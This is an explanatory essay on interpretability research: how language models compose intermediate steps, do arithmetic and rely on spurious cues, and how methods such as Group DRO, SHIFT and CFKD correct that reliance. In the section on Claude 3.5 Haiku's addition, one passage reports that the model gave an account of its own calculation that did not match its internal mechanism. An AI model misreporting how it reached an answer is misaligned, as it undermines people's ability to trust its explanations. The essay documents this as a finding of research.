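Language models often combine intermediate results rather than visible parts such as wheels. Asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model could first work out that the state is Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also go straight from the whole phrase to "Austin", perhaps because the words often appeared together in its training text. Both routes lead to the right answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model took.

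Researchers can test whether a model combines steps by intervening on its internal representations. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and researchers replace its representation of Texas with that of California without changing the question. If the model identifies the state and then uses it to find the capital, the answer should change to Sacramento. If the model goes directly from Dallas to Austin, the answer should stay the same, even if a probe could read "Texas" from the activations. A model that uses both routes could give either answer, depending on which route is stronger.

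### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, traced how strongly the features affected one another on this question, and grouped the important ones by meaning. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate features that raise the score of the word "Austin".

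The researchers then tested the graph by changing features in the model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. They also ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Suppressing the Texas features in the original run and activating the California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. They also tried swapping in places that are not American states, and some of these swaps required activating the new features more strongly.

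Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore had a two-step route from Dallas to Austin, and this route could determine its answer. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside it. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. This is a stronger change than removing the features, and it could outweigh a shortcut that would otherwise matter. The researchers also chose their published examples from their successes, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

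One could also object that the California features came from a run that ended in "Sacramento". If they already carried part of that answer, activating them might have produced "Sacramento" without any second step. A stricter test would take the California features from a question with a different second step, so that the original run never contained the expected answer.

### Two routes through similar questions

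Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) ran a test of this kind as part of a broader study, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* Their 18 tasks all have the form g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second. One task goes from an English word to its opposite and then to the opposite's Spanish translation ("bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico"). Another goes from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year. The prompt gives the model ten examples of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input, and the model has to answer immediately.

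Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to detect the intermediate result. In its final step, a language model multiplies its last activation vector by a matrix to get a score for every word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers and ranks the words by their scores. The reciprocal rank of "authentic" in a layer is 1 if the word comes first there and 1/10 if it comes tenth. The highest reciprocal rank across all layers measures how clearly the intermediate result appeared.

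They analysed examples in which Llama 3 (3B) had answered both steps and the combined question correctly. In 82% of them the measure was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most examples fell clearly on one side. The results varied greatly by task: the opposite word appeared in nearly every example of translating opposites into Spanish, while the director appeared in almost none of the film examples. The traces differed even between adding 10 and doubling and adding 100 and doubling.

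A low value is weaker evidence than a high one, because the logit lens can only detect information stored in the directions the model uses to choose its next word. The director's name might be stored in some other form. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoding method and found broadly similar patterns.

The causal test used two runs. One translated a word's opposite into German, and the other translated a different word's opposite into Spanish. Copying an activation from the German run into the Spanish run raised the score of the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite. Neither run would have produced that word on its own, so the activation must have carried the opposite itself, and the Spanish run must have used it. The effect was smaller for questions about companies. For sums, the copied activation mainly raised the score of the final answer from the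 run it came from, which isn't evidence of a reusable intermediate result.

Whether the model composed steps or answered directly depended on how it represented the inputs and answers. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector they could add to the model's initial vector for each input to bring it close to the output vector for the correct answer. When one vector worked well for a whole task, the model tended to answer directly. How well the vector worked accounted for 65% of the variation across tasks in how clearly the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65), and the average over five models was 66%. The researchers suggest that a model treats a relation as a single step if training has represented it well enough, and composes steps otherwise.

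That is plausible, but the correlation for Llama 3 (3B) is based on only 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. The vectors for different years are also similar, so a single shift may fit birth years well even if the model has not learned a direct link from films to years.

The route a model took was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so models can get the right answer either way. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect composing steps to help with new combinations, but did not test this.

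Logic problems provide a different kind of evidence that language models combine steps. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models facts such as "A is True, B is False", an expression that combines them, and a request for its value. Some problems required working out an intermediate value first. Replacing activations with averages did the most damage in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the expression, and late layers for the request. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt.

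The models evidently process parts of the problem at different depths, but this doesn't show that they compute the intermediate value. The analysis also covers only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after one fact changed. Llama-3.1-8B did this on 38.4% of the problems with the facts first. Random guessing between "True" and "False" would get both versions right 25% of the time, so luck may account for a good share of these problems.

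### Adding with many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a useful second case because we know several procedures for solving it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They located the circuit by replacing activations with those from a different problem and measuring the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs at that position, from about the middle of the network onwards, produce the answer. The circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations.

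They then found that about 200 neurons per layer in these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough for high performance on a given operator. Each neuron becomes active for a certain pattern of numbers and raises or lowers the scores of possible answers. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, when both numbers are the same, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

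Together, such rules can determine an exact answer even if none does alone. In this invented example for 226 − 68, each of three rules adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer wins because it fits all three rules, although every rule also supports some wrong answers.

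An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems to which that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The intact model's errors are also consistent with this explanation. The problems it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

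Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph showed no such procedure, so the model's explanation was not a reliable guide to how it had calculated the sum.

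### Adding with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and a close relative of Llama3-8B. In all three, the activations for a number a roughly follow the formula

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

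Here C is a matrix fitted to the activations, and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, and the a at the start places it on a line. With period 10, the circle is like a clock face with ten hours, and the number's position on it represents the last digit.

Adding two numbers on such a clock means adding their angles. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 has the angle 216° (six units) and 59 has 324° (nine units). The sum is 540°, which is the same position as 180°, or five units, the last digit of 95. The circle with period 100 gives 95, but 195 has the same position on it, so the linear part is needed to distinguish them. Researchers first described this "Clock" algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition, the standard example of grokking.

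In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted either the real activation vector for the right number or one of several approximations of it. The table shows how much each insertion raised the correct answer's score in the layer where that insertion worked best.

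| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions of variation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of the information the models use, and it does better than the nine directions in which the activations vary most. For multiplication and division, it does worse than those directions, so the models must also use information that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this and limit their claim about the algorithm to addition.

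### Heuristics or an algorithm?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* on opposite sides of a debate between heuristics and algorithms. On the algorithmic side, it also cites reports that attention heads pass on carries in some models, and that other models add columns first and then carry.

But the two accounts describe largely the same networks at different levels. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be detecting one position on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be detecting a stretch of the line. The model would then represent numbers using the circles and the line, and the heuristics would describe how individual neurons use that representation. Nikankin and colleagues allow for this, saying that such periodic features are only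 part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts still differ on whether one coherent operation produces the sum.

Each heuristic neuron matches a pattern, because it compares the activations with stored weights by an inner product. Together, the neurons produce the right answer by combining their rules rather than by storing each answer. They must share these rules across many problems, because there are about half a million additions in which both numbers and their sum are below 1,000, and Nikankin and colleagues examined 3,200 important neurons per operator. Schoolbook addition also relies on a memorised table of the sums of any two digits.

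A bag of heuristics has no general method for handling larger numbers. At school, we learn to apply the same small table to each column in turn, which works for numbers of any length. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results around 15,000. If a model relies on such neurons, we should expect scattered errors within the range it has learned and mostly wrong answers beyond it. That prediction is more useful than deciding whether the heuristics count as an algorithm.

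Comparing these models with school arithmetic is somewhat unfair, because they receive a number such as 226 as a single unit of text rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which receive digits one at a time might work differently. They also defined the types of heuristic themselves, and a coherent procedure could look like a bag of rules to someone who examines one neuron at a time.

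A model can also reuse its narrow rules in unfamiliar settings. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year of publication, 1995. The feature helps because 1995 is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 also feed into the multiplication, so the model uses 9 as an intermediate result as well as a possible answer.

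Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested reuse more systematically in three Llama models. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the most important neurons for each form. The three lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Neurons further down the ranking were more specific to one form.

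They then took calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

The repair doesn't fully establish this. The copied neurons are in the second half of the network, at the position where the model produces its answer, so they may already carry the correct result. If so, copying them could fix a failure whatever its cause. The experiment does show that the last layers can use the same activations regardless of the form of the question. If a model solves a sum but fails the matching word problem, it may still have a working mechanism for addition that received the wrong input.

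### Older tests of composition

Researchers tested whether networks could handle new combinations of familiar parts before they could look for intermediate results inside large models. In Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's SCAN benchmark (2018), a network had to translate commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, but showed other verbs in many combinations. A person who understood "walk twice" and "jump" would also understand "jump twice". Networks trained from scratch did very well on a random selection of new commands but almost always failed on new combinations with "jump".

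The SCAN results are no longer evidence of a general limit. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite a 2020 study in which a language model with general pre-training matched or beat architectures designed for this kind of generalisation. SCAN tested what small networks learned from its own training examples, whereas a pre-trained model has already learned from much more data.

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap. They tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and general knowledge that each required combining two facts. Of the questions for which a model can correctly state both facts separately, the gap is the share it still gets wrong. For example, if a model states both facts correctly for 80 questions but answers only 60 of those questions correctly, the gap is 20/80, or 25%.

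Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four of their tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

A number followed by "B" is a model's size in billions of weights. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement levelled off, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion weights than with 70 billion. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They can also compose by writing down the first result and then reading it back.

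Part of the gap comes from how Khandelwal and Pavlick posed the questions. The model had to guess the task from ten examples, and "add 100 and double" is harder to work out from inputs and outputs than either step alone. When the prompt stated the task, the gap shrank faster with model size and reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't measure the best current ones.

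*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, examined longer chains of steps, such as those in multi-digit multiplication. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems required more steps. The paper's explanation is that models match fragments of a problem with fragments of computations from their training data, without learning a general procedure for combining them.

The fall in accuracy does not by itself prove this. A model that followed a correct procedure but got each step right only 98% of the time would complete 20 steps without error 67% of the time, and 50 steps only 36% of the time. A model that joins familiar fragments is also composing to some extent, though from larger pieces than a general procedure would use. Current models are much better at mathematics than those of 2023, so the failures reported in the paper should be read as evidence about those earlier models,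 and its explanation as a hypothesis to test inside newer ones.

### Why behaviour is not enough

In the 2022 talk *No One Metric is Enough!*, Pavlick argues that success on new combinations is neither necessary nor sufficient for composition. She defines a composition as a representation made of reusable parts, so a system that can represent "the cat on the mat" can use the same parts for "the mat on the cat". One test of new combinations is whether a network that saw blue squares and red circles in training can name a blue circle.

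A network that correctly labels a picture of a blue circle may still lack separate representations of colour and shape. Blue circles may have appeared in a training set too large to inspect. The network could also place the new picture between familiar ones and choose the right label from that position, without separating colour from shape.

A model that fails the test may still compose colour and shape. It might represent them separately but mistake the blue for red, or it might have seen so many red circles that this expectation outweighs what is in the picture. Pavlick concludes that we have to examine the representations themselves, though behavioural tests remain useful for finding out what a model does.

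### Riddles without a trick

One recent test of whether models recall whole patterns uses altered riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In a well-known one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

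They gave both versions to nine language models, ten times each, and to 100 people, each of whom answered six questions.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8% of their errors on these came from treating them as trick questions. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did best, scoring 91% over both versions. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the results apply to quick answers.

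Fascendini and colleagues also checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that recall contributed to the answers, so the 84.9% score on the original riddles is a poor measure of how well the models can solve unfamiliar ones.

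The models that made errors on altered riddles may still have been able to count from Friday to Monday. As with Dallas, they may have both a direct route and a step-by-step route, and very familiar text could make the direct route dominate. The question "How is that possible?" also suggests there is something to explain. To investigate further, one could suppress the activations that represent the remembered answer and check whether the model then treats "Monday" as an ordinary day of the week.

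Success on an altered riddle also doesn't show that a model reasoned from the content. The model might have learned to avoid the usual answer when a familiar riddle has small changes, and so do well without working through each one.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

People often cite errors of this kind as proof that language models only match patterns, assuming that a system which really reasons wouldn't make them. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption by giving 142 people and 46 language models the same questions about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the task is to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often chose "warmer", although they did well when the soup was on the stove.

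People answered 71% of the questions correctly. On questions about who is north of what, they did better when the question mentioned a city (64%) than when it mentioned a nearby object such as a painting (58%), although the logic is the same. When a second group of 70 people later returned to the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even defend them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

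Gemma-4-12b had the results most like people's, with a correlation of 0.89 across question types. It answered only 61% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, better than people, but their pattern of errors was less human.

People are also sensitive to irrelevant details when they reason, so this sensitivity doesn't prove that a language model isn't reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. As evidence, they identified neurons in language models that respond to the specific content of a question and others that respond to its abstract structure. Intervening on the content-sensitive neurons had more effect on how closely the models' answers resembled people's than intervening on the structure-sensitive ones.

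This explains the model's resemblance to people better than it explains how the model reasons. Since people make many mistakes on these questions, a model can become less like them by answering more accurately. The neurons that make a model's errors resemble human errors may not be the ones that produce its correct answers. We also can't run the same intervention on people to see whether their errors have the same cause.

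## Does the network rely on a spurious cue that we already suspect?

A network can match templates or combine steps and still base its answer on the wrong evidence. This is easiest to check when researchers already suspect a particular cue, such as the grass behind a cow. They can then find or make inputs in which the cue points to the wrong answer, and see whether the network gives that answer or the right one.

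### Waterbirds and the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a benchmark for this called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs in which people had marked each bird's outline, then pasted them onto water scenes (oceans and lakes) or land scenes (forests) from another collection. A network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

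Bird and background together define four groups. The last column gives the accuracy of an imaginary classifier that sees only the background.

| Group | Training pictures | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

This classifier would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95%, without ever looking at a bird. Its worst-group accuracy would be 0%:

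worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / pictures in g)

The test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues report an average that weights each group by its share of the training set.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The smallest group makes up 1.2% of that average, so improving its accuracy from 60% to 100% would raise the average by less than half a point. The network classified the training pictures correctly in every group, but what it had learned about the exceptions didn't carry over to new birds.

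When training stopped after a single pass through the data, which leaves less opportunity to memorise exceptions, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. This network therefore behaved much like the background-only classifier.

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. With the same early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. It needs a group label for every training picture, so someone has to know the cue before training starts.

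### Three tests of reliance

Comparing groups is the easiest test, but a group can score low for reasons other than the spurious cue. For example, waterbirds are rarer than landbirds in the training set, so a network may do worse on them whatever the background. It is therefore better to compare waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water than with landbirds.

The comparison can still be misleading. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, including one in which every bird appears on a plain grey background. They tested each network on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on birds with grey ones.

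| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the last row could not have learned the correlation from these pictures, yet on ordinary backgrounds it did hardly better than the network trained with the 95% correlation. Scenery that it had not seen during this training may have lowered its accuracy. All the networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it could have learned an association between birds and water there. We can't distinguish between these explanations from accuracy by group.

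The second test is to edit only the cue in the input, as the grey pictures do. Removing the background raised the accuracy of the network trained with a perfect correlation from 38.4% to 94.0%. The network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the others had, but the backgrounds were causing it to misclassify them.

Removing a cue can itself affect the network's answer, though. Kirichenko and colleagues also used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object, such as a coat or a dress, below. They point out that blacking out the top half may not stop a network from using it. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty half may count as evidence for 1. Swapping the cue avoids this problem. For example, Fel and colleagues test each bird on both land and water, so only the type of background changes.

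Most photographs don't come with the outlines needed for cutting and pasting, but a generative model can edit them instead. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe counterfactual explainers, programs that search for a small, realistic change to a picture that flips the network's prediction. In one example, a network is trained to recognise smiles, and most of the smiling faces in its training set have a bolder watermark. If the explainer flips the prediction to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder without changing the mouth, the network relies on the watermark. The change has to be realistic because faint noise can also flip a prediction without revealing any concept.

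The third test changes the cue's feature inside the network and leaves the picture alone. Fel and colleagues find a direction for the background from pictures of the same birds on water and on land. They average the difference between the two activation vectors and scale the result to length one, which gives v. To swap the background of a picture with activations z for that of another picture with activations z̃, they compute

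z′ = z − (z·v)v + (z̃·v)v

and run the rest of the network on z′. If the answer changes, the later layers rely on this direction. If it stays the same, they may still be reading the background from some other direction. This test is also only as good as v, because a direction that mixes the background with the bird would change both.

### Why finding the cue with a probe isn't enough

A probe can find a concept that the network hardly uses, as with the phrase boundaries in BERT. Deep Feature Reweighting, a method by Kirichenko and colleagues for repairing networks, shows that this also holds for spurious cues. It keeps every layer of a trained network fixed except the last, which computes the class scores from the activations before it. A new last layer is then trained on a small set of pictures with equally many from each group.

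Suppose those activations consist of two numbers: b, which is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g, which is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the original last layer computes b + 2g and outputs "waterbird" when the result is positive, a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified. A new last layer that computes 2b + 0.5g gives the same picture 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it is classified correctly. A probe can read g perfectly in both cases because the activations are identical, but the background determines the answer only in the first network.

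The same thing happened in real networks. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining the last layer.

| Task | Suspected cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | words such as "no" or "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
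| Toxic comment or not | mention of a group, such as Christians | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These results are close to those of Group DRO, which needs far more group labels. The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue was useful.

Finding the right concept with a probe doesn't rule out reliance on a spurious cue either. In one experiment, each picture had a digit in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, networks scored 0% on pictures whose halves disagreed, yet a linear classifier could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy using the networks' activations. The classifier didn't work well when the bottom half showed cars and trucks instead, so a network doesn't always learn a difficult concept that it doesn't need.

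Retraining only the last layer can't remove every bias. In pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

Retraining also requires a small dataset that the spurious features do not affect, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes it. To build one, someone has to know the cue and find enough counterexamples.

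### SHIFT

People can instead judge directly which features a classifier should ignore. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced this approach as SHIFT, short for spurious human-interpretable feature trimming. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on a language model's activations, using the biased data.
2. Find the autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's output.
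3. Look at the text that activates each feature, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
4. Ablate the irrelevant features. In one variant, also retrain the classifier on what remains.

The test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier has to name the person's profession, but in its training data one profession is typically male and the other female. Some of the influential features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* responded to terms from medicine or academia. Others detected the word "he" or female names, and these are the ones to remove. The researchers couldn't interpret the activations of individual neurons in this way, so running SHIFT on neurons was impractical.

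The usual measures are profession accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy with which the classifier's answers predict gender. On a test set with two professions and equal numbers of men and women in each, a classifier that used only gender would score 50%, 0% and 100%, while a perfect one would score 100%, 100% and 50%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports 88.5%, 76.0% and 54.0% for SHIFT with a general-purpose autoencoder, so the repaired classifier depended very little on gender. Most of the improvement came from ablating the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this experiment, with three language models and a different way of ranking the features.

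The experiment shows what the added classifier relied on and how well the autoencoder separated gender from profession. It leaves open whether the language model itself uses gender when it writes about nurses.

Ablation can also remove too much. A feature that responds to female names may respond to nursing terms as well, and then removing it would cost the classifier useful evidence. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a repair should remove the correlation rather than the concept, because the model may have legitimate uses for the concept. Their method applies while a pre-trained model is learning a new task. Suppose a weight matrix detects the unwanted concept along direction v and responds along direction u. Before each update, the method removes the part of the gradient G that would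 change this connection:

G ← G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The brackets stand for the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The model still uses the concept as it did before but, to a first approximation, does not learn to rely on it more through this connection. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary training also moved the model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right. The method cut this drift by more than half, and the financial advice improved.

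### A score for sparse autoencoders

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a test of the autoencoders themselves. A program replaces the human judge. It ablates the features that seem most responsible for the spurious signal and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the accuracy before ablation, A_abl the accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 60%, 81% and 95%, the score is 21/35 = 0.6, meaning that ablation closed 60% of the gap. The score is negative if ablation does more harm than good.

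An autoencoder can score low even if it has found features for gender. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined the features of eight autoencoders and ablated the 20 most related to gender. The simplest way of combining them did worse than the baselines. The paper suggests that more than 20 similar features encoded gender, in which case the classifier could still read it from the rest.

Researchers now use the score to compare ways of training autoencoders. Brzozowski and Chung found that their aligned training improved the score at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M, a small language model. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better when about 110 features or fewer were active at a time, and aligned training did better above that. They suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, but the Gemma result is evidence against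 this, since an autoencoder with more active features is less selective.

### Penalising reliance during training

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need counterexamples. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, there are none, and the labels give no reason to prefer the bird to the background. Fel and colleagues supply that reason with a penalty on reliance:

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν(z, v)²

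Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, v is the direction of the unwanted cue, and ν measures how much the class score s depends on it. The simplest choice is ν = ∇s(z) · v, which TCAV calculates for a concept vector. Another choice is the change in s when the cue's component is replaced with that of another picture.

In the example with two numbers, if the correlation is perfect, b and g are equal on every training picture. The last layers b + 2g and 3b then give the same scores on those pictures, so their task loss is the same. But the background's direction is (0, 1), so ν is 2 for b + 2g and 0 for 3b. The penalty is therefore 4λ for b + 2g, which uses the background, and zero for 3b, which doesn't.

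Fel and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning all the weights of DINOv2, a pre-trained vision transformer, on a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds and a perfect correlation between bird type and background. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the different versions of the penalty on the last layer. Some versions left the background almost perfectly detectable along its original direction, so the network still encoded the cue but no longer relied on it.

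The information about what to ignore came from 128 extra pictures, which showed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. The method didn't use the bird labels of these pictures, but someone still had to know the cue and make the pairs. The method recalculated v from these pictures every 100 training steps.

The choice of direction strongly affected worst-group accuracy. With the pre-trained layers fixed, the average difference between backgrounds gave about 90%, while the direction of a linear probe gave about 80%. The probe's direction is the one that best detects the background, which may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the background changes. Fel and colleagues call Waterbirds a toy setting, and few real cues come with such well-matched pairs.

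### When counterexamples are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods in less favourable conditions. They used five image collections with these suspected cues:

- the brightness of the background, when the task is to judge the brightness of a small square
- a watermark, when the task is to recognise smiles
- gender, when the task is to recognise blond hair
- a hospital's typical colour cast, when the task is to find breast cancer in tissue
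- the size of an ovarian follicle, when the task is to judge its maturity

They made two versions of each of the first four collections, each with 800 training pictures and 200 for choosing settings. In one version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures in each class, and in the other it was skewed in only one class. Each rare group had eight training pictures. They left the follicle collection unchanged, and it had larger groups and a weaker correlation. The networks started from random weights, unlike those in the Waterbirds experiments.

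The methods included last-layer retraining and Group DRO. P-ClArC replaces the activations' component along the cue's direction with an average value. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on the squared product of the gradient and the cue's direction, which is essentially the simplest version of Fel and colleagues' penalty.

The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits pictures to flip the network's answer and shows the edited pictures to a teacher. If the teacher says that the true class hasn't changed, the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. For instance, if the edit made a watermark bolder but didn't add a smile to the face, the edited picture becomes another example of "not smiling".

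The table gives the mean over all nine datasets when the methods that needed group labels had correct ones.

| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

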